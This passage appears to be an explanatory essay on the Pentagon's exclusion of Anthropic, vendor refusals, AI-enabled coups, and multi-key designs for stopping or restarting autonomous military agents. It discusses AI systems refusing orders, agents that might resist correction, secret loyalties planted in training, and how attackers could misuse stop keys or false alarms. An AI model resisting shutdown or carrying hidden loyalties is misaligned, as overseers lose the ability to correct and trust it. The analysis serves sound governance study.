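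On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic's exclusion from defence contracts remains in force. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

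### A private veto or an outside check

The best argument for the government is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued that decisions about war must stay with accountable officials. It added that a vendor who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no harm (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). People could die if a model refuses during an operation, and a crew facing an incoming missile has no time to call the supplier.

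The risk also grows with the number of suppliers. If a weapon depended on five companies, and each independently permitted 95% of lawful operations, all five would permit only about 77% of them (0.95⁵).

The best argument for letting suppliers refuse some uses is that "all lawful uses" in practice means whatever the executive's own lawyers consider lawful. Much military and intelligence work is secret, so the people it affects may never get to challenge it. A supplier's refusal is one of the few limits that officials cannot lift on their own. Anthropic says in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Judge Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

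A private veto is most dangerous if a vendor can stop a system in the middle of an operation, which the government no longer claims Anthropic can do. An open refusal before a sale leaves the customer time to find another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many to choose from, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks. Competition makes a private veto less dangerous, but it also means that one company's refusal only weakly protects the public. Training a system to refuse falls between the two cases, because the company does it before the sale but the customer may discover it only during an operation.

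### Soldiers who can refuse

A president who wants to use the army against parliament needs thousands of people to cooperate. In South Korea in 2024, some of them cooperated only half-heartedly. The Constitutional Court later attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

People who seize power have always needed others to fight for them and run the state, and those others could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the same work, a leader no longer needs those people's consent, and the systems will obey unless somebody has designed them not to. A head of government could openly demand systems loyal to one person, or someone involved in training could plant a secret loyalty that appears only later. The risk of secret loyalties applies to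 vendors as much as to governments, so it partly supports the Pentagon's worry about who shapes its models.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, dividing control so that no small group commands the most capable systems, and making rules against using AI for coups. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order them, and consider this most important for agents that exercise government power. If the base's agent were designed this way and also supplied the town's electricity, it would refuse the commander's order to black out the courthouse to prevent a hearing.

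One objection to letting an agent refuse illegal orders is that the law is often unclear. An agent that weighed every order like a judge would be slow and often wrong, and an enemy could feed it false evidence to make a lawful order look illegal. Limiting refusals to plainly unlawful orders, the standard usually applied to soldiers, would reduce these problems, but the agent would then obey most orders that a skilled lawyer could defend.

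Another objection is that whoever controls the training controls the agent's idea of the law. A leader planning a coup could order a new version without the refusals, or have a compliant legislature change the law first. People would have to notice the new version, which is easier if an outside body tests every update.

Copies of one model also provide a much weaker check than a group of people. Suppose 100 soldiers receive an illegal order, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If 100 copies of a model all respond the same way, and the model has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is 90%. Real soldiers influence each other, so the chance that they all obey is higher than the first figure, and history has many cases of whole units obeying terrible orders. But an AI force would need a far more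 reliable tendency to refuse than any single soldier has.

An agent that refuses an order must also do so passively and still let people shut it down, just as a soldier who will not fire on a crowd can hand over the rifle. Otherwise the agent will resist correction whenever it believes the law supports its refusal, and it may be mistaken or under an attacker's control.

In the United States, the D.C. Circuit's ruling could discourage vendors from building such systems. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to operate lawfully, which seems to leave room for refusing illegal orders. But a vendor and the Pentagon may disagree about what is illegal, and good intentions would not protect the vendor from exclusion.

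### Sharing the keys

Instead of choosing one holder, the commander could give keys to three people and decide how many of them must agree. If each key is independently usable with probability *p*, the chance that enough keys are usable is

- any one of three: 1 − (1 − *p*)³
- two of three: 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³
- all three: *p*³.

Suppose each key holder has a 0.9 chance of being reachable when the agent needs stopping, and an attacker has a 0.05 chance each year of getting control of any particular key.

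| Keys needed | Honest holders can act | Attacker can act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.999 | 0.143 |
| Two | 0.972 | 0.007 |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.0001 |

The right number of keys depends on how much harm a stop does. In the earlier example, a faulty agent does 100 units of harm if it carries on, while stopping it does 50 units if nobody is ready to take over and 5 if a trained crew is. Suppose the agent develops such a fault once a year, and an attacker who has enough keys uses them once to stop a healthy agent. With one key and no trained crew, the avoidable harm each year is 0.001 × (100 − 50) from missed stops plus 0.143 × 50 from malicious ones, or about 7.2 units.

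| Keys needed to stop | No trained crew | Trained crew |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Two | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| All three | 13.6 | 25.7 |

Without a trained crew, the base should require two keys to stop the agent, because a malicious stop does so much harm. One key is better when there is a trained crew, so practising manual operation also makes it safer to let one person stop the agent.

Starting a system should usually require more keys than stopping it. Once the base is in its safe state, a delay in restarting the agent does little harm for some hours, but a malicious start could give an attacker control of 28 breakers. Requiring two keys cuts the attacker's chance of starting the agent from 14% to 0.7%, and the honest holders can still restart it 97% of the time. One person can also see that something is wrong, such as smoke coming from a generator, but confirming that everything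 is in order takes more people, since the engineer can check the breakers but may not know whether the agent's software is clean. The two-person rule for nuclear launches is the same kind of precaution, used for an action that nobody can undo.

These figures assume that the keys fail independently. If all three holders rely on one radio link that is down 5% of the time, the chance of stopping the agent cannot exceed 0.95, even if any one key is enough. Holders who share a boss are not independent either. A president who can dismiss the engineer, the commander and the defence secretary may effectively hold all three keys, so dividing them protects against thieves and rogue officers but not the president.

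If the vendor were one of three holders, and two had to agree to switch the system off, the vendor could neither switch it off alone nor stop the other two from doing so. This might satisfy NSPM-11 if the government approved the arrangement. But if the other two holders both answer to the president, they can always outvote the vendor.

An effective check on the president must require the consent of someone outside the executive. Courts and legislatures are too slow to approve each operation, but they could control a lease, which is authority that expires unless renewed. The US Constitution similarly limits army appropriations to two years, so an army eventually runs out of money if Congress stops funding it. The authority for an autonomous force could expire each year unless Congress votes to renew it. That would not stop a coup in progress, but no president could legally keep such a force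 for long without support in Congress.

### When an easy stop helps an attacker

An enemy who obtains a stop key will use it when it does the most harm. For a missile defence battery, this is just before an attack, so the average harm from a wrongful stop greatly understates the danger. If one key were enough to stop the battery, the enemy would have a 14% chance each year of being able to switch it off.

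A switch held by a vendor could be worse. Suppose 40 batteries use the same model and the vendor can stop them all. If the vendor has the same 5% chance of losing its key each year, that is also the chance that an enemy can disable all 40 at once. If each battery has its own three keys and stopping it takes two, the enemy has to take at least 80 keys. This is a strong argument for NSPM-11's rule on vendors, whether or not the vendor is trustworthy. A vendor that finds a dangerous fault still needs a fast way to warn the crews, who can then decide whether to stop their batteries.

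An attacker without a key may still be able to cause a shutdown by using a false alarm to persuade an honest operator to switch the system off. If all three key holders see the same alarm, requiring three keys adds little protection. At least one of them needs a separate source of evidence, such as a person standing next to the generators.

The base can make an easy stop less useful to an attacker by limiting how long it lasts. One key could suspend the agent for 30 minutes while a relay sheds load, and a longer stop would need a second key. After a suspension, the two other holders could cancel a key they believe an attacker has, so that the attacker cannot use it to suspend the agent again.

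Half an hour is far too long to wait to switch off a missile battery under attack. Switching off the whole battery should take two people, both close enough to act within seconds. Any crew member should still be able to hold back a single shot, because the aircraft on the screen may be a friendly Tornado returning to base.
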